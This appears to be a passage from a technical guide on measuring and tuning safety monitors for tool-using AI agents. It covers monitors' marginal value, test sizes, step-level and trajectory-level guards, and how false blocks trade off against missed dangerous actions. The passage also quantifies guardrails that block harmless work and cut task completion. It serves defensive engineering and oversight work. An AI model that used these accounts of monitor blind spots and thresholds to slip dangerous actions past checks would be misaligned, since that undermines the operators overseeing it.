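Task completion can fall even when the false alarm rate stays the same. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five sets of rules for agents that use tools. The three most lenient sets prevented no violations, and agents completed 36% of tasks under them. The next set prevented 60% of violations and cut completion to 13%. The strictest prevented 68% and cut completion to 7%. The last two sets had the same false block rate, 6.7%, so a company that looked only at that rate would have missed the drop in completion from 13% to 7%.

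### What does each monitor add?

A monitor's marginal value is what the stack would lose without it. If any monitor can block an action on its own, removing one lets through the dangerous actions that only it caught and avoids the false alarms that only it raised. Actions that another monitor also flagged would still be blocked.

Suppose a company tests an action classifier, a keyword filter and a scanner for data leaks on 10,000 harmless actions and 200 dangerous ones. These invented counts show which monitors flagged each action:

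| Flagged by | Harmless actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 20 | 50 |
| Filter only | 90 | 2 |
| Scanner only | 30 | 16 |
| Classifier and filter | 15 | 40 |
| Classifier and scanner | 5 | 20 |
| Filter and scanner | 10 | 4 |
| All three | 10 | 48 |
| None | 9,820 | 20 |

The stack flags 180 harmless actions (1.8%) and catches 180 dangerous ones (90%). Tested alone, the filter catches 94 dangerous actions and the scanner catches 88, but the other monitors also catch 92 of the filter's 94. Removing the filter would lose two catches and avoid 90 false alarms, while removing the scanner would lose 16 catches and avoid 30 false alarms.

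Whether two catches are worth 90 false alarms depends on how common dangerous actions are in real work, where they are far rarer than in the test set. The filter alone catches 1% of dangerous actions (2 of 200), so if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in some earlier examples, it raises about 9,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The table below assumes that a person checks every alarm at a cost of $5.

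| Monitor | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80 | $400 |
| Scanner | 375 | about $1,900 |
| Filter | 9,000 | $45,000 |

If each extra catch prevents an average loss of $10,000, the company should keep the classifier and the scanner but not the filter in its present form. Before dropping the filter, it should look at those 90 false alarms. Suppose 80 of them come from one rule that fires on the word "token" in test files, and that this rule made neither of the filter's two unique catches. Deleting the rule would lower the filter's cost to $5,000 per extra catch and the stack's false alarm rate from 1.8% to 1.0%, without losing any of the 180 catches. The company should therefore keep the filter, delete the rule, and test the stack again on new sessions.

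If alarms went back to the agent instead of to a person, the original filter would be worth keeping as it is. At ten cents per retry, it would cost only $900 per extra catch.

Developers should remove monitors one at a time and recount the catches after each removal. Two identical monitors each have a marginal value of zero, but removing both would lose everything that only they catch. In the example, removing only the filter would lose two catches and removing only the scanner would lose 16, but removing both would lose 22, because both catch four dangerous actions that no other monitor catches.

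In a cascade, the count for the second monitor is different because removing it would bring back the false alarms it had cleared and catch the dangerous actions it had let through. If a monitor changes the input to other monitors, the company also has to rerun the stack without it, because the old verdicts no longer apply.

Pal and colleagues tested an addition of this kind on a guardrail that compares each message with a list of what the agent is meant to do. Adding a list of forbidden requests raised recall from 95.3% to 98.0%, but it raised the false-block rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. Those rates imply about 27 more correct blocks and 46 more false ones. About half of the test messages were ones the guardrail should block. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such messages, so the second list would add many more false blocks there for each extra correct one.

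A monitor's marginal value also depends on the agent's model. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested a check that reads an agent's text before allowing its tool calls. The check cut unsafe runs from 8.0% to 2.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 16.8% to 14.0% with GPT-5.3. They suggest that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually doesn't make the tool call either. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore have to measure every monitor again.

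### How large does the test have to be?

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, which is 0.03% for a test of 10,000 actions. A monitor that passed such a test without a false alarm could therefore still raise about 30 a day if it checks 100,000 harmless actions daily.

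Miss rates are usually less certain than false alarm rates, because dangerous examples are hard to collect. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode came from nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. To narrow that range to about two percentage points either way, Anthropic would need around 1,350 dangerous actions.

In the three-monitor example, the filter made two unique catches in 200, so its true rate of unique catches could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even at 3.6%, the original filter would cost about $12,600 per extra catch, so the decision to change it is sound. The case for keeping the retuned filter is much weaker, because it could cost anywhere from about $1,400 to $41,000 per extra catch. To decide whether to keep it, the company needs more dangerous examples of the kinds the filter is supposed to catch.

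These ranges assume that the actions are independent. If 10,000 actions come from 100 sessions and false alarms cluster within sessions, the test may be little more precise than one with a few hundred independent actions. One solution is to repeatedly draw whole sessions at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty, including the effect of clustering.

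Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, counts whole tasks for this reason. As with E-valuator, a 5% false alarm budget requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks, while a 10% budget requires 29. One test had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks, so Gao set no threshold. This effectively turned the alarm off, and Gao did not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success.

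Comparing two versions of a stack takes less data if both are run on the same actions, because only the actions where their results differ affect the comparison. If the new version catches 12 dangerous actions that the old one missed and misses two that the old one caught, it is probably better at catching them, even if the uncertainty ranges for the two miss rates overlap.

### Judging whole sessions and single steps

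A monitor should be tested at the point where it will act. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared guards on complete agent runs (trajectories) and on single steps. They scored the guards by average F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard | Whole trajectories | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 79.4 | 65.5 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 61.1 |
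| TS-Guard | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |

The two columns come from different benchmarks, so a gap between them could partly reflect a difference in difficulty. But difficulty alone can't explain why AgentDoG scores 19 points higher than TS-Guard on trajectories and 19 points lower on steps. The general model AgentDoG was built from scored 63.3 on trajectories and 69.2 on steps, so AgentDoG's training seems to have raised the first score and lowered the second.

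In a further analysis, AgentDoG correctly judged 98.8% of unsafe items but only 26.5% of safe ones. If such a guard could block actions, it would wrongly stop about three in four safe items. One plausible reason guards perform differently on finished runs and single steps is that a finished run shows what happened, whereas a guard checking a step has to predict the result. A company that picks its action classifier from a ranking of trajectory guards could get far more false alarms than it expected.

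The researchers trained their own guard, StepGuard, on both kinds of judgement. Good scores in both columns didn't guarantee that agents could still complete harmless tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before. On AgentHarm, whose harmless tasks resemble its harmful ones, completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. With ShieldAgent, which had the second-best trajectory score of the four, completion fell to 18.7%.

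### Disputed labels and changing traffic

The same monitor decisions can produce very different false alarm rates, depending on how the test messages are labeled. Pal and colleagues' test included messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to leak data. The guardrail blocked 92% of these. Its false block rate is 3.6% if these messages are labeled as ones it should block, and 17.1% if they are labeled as ones it should allow.

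A company should decide how to label such cases before it sees the results. Reviewers will still disagree, as Turan's simulated reviewers did, so the company can have two people label each flagged action and keep a separate category for disputes. If 40 of the 180 false alarms in the three-monitor example were disputed, the false alarm rate would be between 1.4% and 1.8%.

Using a model to label the results doesn't remove the problem. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same grading model the same text twice, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. They had it judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. In a sample of responses where all five verdicts agreed, a human annotator disagreed with the model on 21%. Errors of this size can easily hide a difference of two or three percentage points between stacks, though they matter less when one stack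 stops 90% of attacks and another stops 30%.

Labels and thresholds also go out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor had to update its guardrail for 15 new threat scenarios between April and June 2026. This is the vendor's own account, but it suggests that a set of dangerous examples from last year will miss some current attacks. Harmless work changes too, for example when a team adopts a tool whose commands are new to the monitor.

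In one of Gao's tests, thresholds designed to keep false alarms to 10% of tasks raised them on 18.7% to 20.0% of new tasks. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or more would occur by chance only about once in 570 tests, so the new tasks probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

Updating a monitor can also make it worse at detecting some kinds of harm. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, Llama Guard 2 caught 36% of the harmful programming items, but the larger version of its successor, Llama Guard 3, caught only 7.5%. The company should therefore rerun the full test whenever it changes a monitor, the agent's model or the agent's tools.

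Pal and colleagues measure and tune monitors with three sets of examples: clear cases that must never fail, attacks and difficult boundary cases, and recent live traffic. They keep the examples used for tuning separate from those used for testing. A new version must pass all three sets, run in shadow mode, and then block only a limited share of traffic before it takes over. If something goes wrong, the previous version stays in place.

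### What each way of tuning costs in detection

Raising every threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but there are more selective options:

| Choice | How it reduces false alarms | What it can cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| A shared false alarm budget | Restricts the monitors whose alarms add the fewest catches | Dangerous actions that fall below the new thresholds |
| More context for the monitor | Helps it recognise legitimate work | Irrelevant or hostile material can hide the danger |
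| Responses graded by severity | Turns doubtful blocks into warnings or log entries | Harm that happens before anyone acts on the warning |
| Exemptions for vetted users | Skips a monitor for people with a legitimate need | Whatever that monitor would have caught in their accounts |

A **shared budget** limits the total number of false alarms across the whole stack, as in the earlier budget formula, so the company can trade false alarms between monitors. Suppose raising the scanner's threshold avoids 20 false alarms and loses one catch, while lowering the classifier's threshold adds 20 false alarms and six catches. Making both changes gains five catches within the same budget. The company has to count these catches with the other monitors running, since a catch that another monitor already makes adds nothing.

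A tight false alarm budget can keep a monitor from catching anything. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for monitors that predict when an agent will fail, with a false alarm budget of 10%. In 25 of 48 test runs, the monitor never raised an alert. On one benchmark, however, a version of it caught 84% of failures with an 8.8% false alarm rate. Gao found a similar problem in a monitor that ranked dangerous attempts above harmless ones 92% of the time. At the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained a dangerous attempt. A good ranking score therefore can't replace measuring detection at the threshold the company will use.

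More context can reduce both kinds of error when it supplies the missing fact. Yang and colleagues did this by adding the user's unstated rules to the request. But extra context can also hide danger, as the pictures of the room did in Wang and colleagues' test. Longer reasoning isn't a reliable fix either. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), guardrails that reasoned at length took up to 8.6 seconds per check, while fast classifiers took less than a tenth of a second. The guardrails tuned to catch the most attacks also had more false positives.

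**Graded responses** change what a monitor stops, without necessarily changing what it detects. Verma and colleagues tested their own product, a check that allows a tool call, warns about it or blocks it. The share of unsafe runs fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, with a false positive rate of 2.2% and almost no change in task completion. Having the agent revise blocked plans brought unsafe runs down to 7.1%, but the further drop could be due to chance.

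*NEXUS* (2026) found that changing the thresholds for choosing between responses affected which response its system chose, but not how many unsafe plans the system caught or how many safe ones it blocked. This was because separate fixed rules fired on every unsafe plan in the test. The paper acknowledges that a test with more medium-risk plans could give a different result. A company should include such plans in its own tests before concluding that it can safely relax a threshold.

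**Exemptions** work best when a few users trigger most of the false alarms. Suppose vetted security staff account for 60% of a monitor's false alarms and 5% of the dangerous actions it catches. Exempting them would cut false alarms by 60% and lower the monitor's recall from, say, 90% to 85.5%. Recall could fall further, because attackers would have a reason to steal exempt accounts. An exemption is safer if it is temporary and applies to only one monitor and one kind of work.

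When a monitor stops legitimate work because it lacks a specific fact, the best first step is to supply that fact, since doing so may not reduce detection. Graded responses suit actions that people can undo, but a block with a narrow exemption is usually better for actions they can't undo, such as sending out secrets.

### Tuning several guardrails together

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 tune several guardrails together. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that setting one threshold on one signal was simple and effective, and left combining several signals to future work. Most of the studies above compare a few ready-made versions of a stack without searching for the best combination of settings.

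Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, ran a small search of this kind. The system had four optional safety instructions and a filter with three settings, for 48 combinations in total. Abdulkadir tested all of them on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. A standard optimisation program then found similarly good combinations in 24 quick trials, which took about an eighth of the time.

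The search method looks useful, but the results are a poor guide to which combination to choose. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 22% means the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 36%, and the best score among 48 combinations will be partly due to luck. The same classifier also acted as both the filter and the judge. One filter setting replaced any answer the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher with a refusal, yet the classifier still rated about 90% of the final answers to jailbreak prompts as harmful. It may have been reacting to the prompts or counting the refusals as harmful.

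The optimiser ranked combinations by a single score, which gave each type of attack four times as much weight as problems with harmless prompts. A combination could therefore score better by reducing one type of attack by one percentage point, even if those problems rose by almost four points. Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand and suggests that real products set limits instead. A company could first rule out every combination that exceeds its false alarm limit or finishes too few tasks, then choose the one that catches the most danger and test it again on sessions not used in the search.
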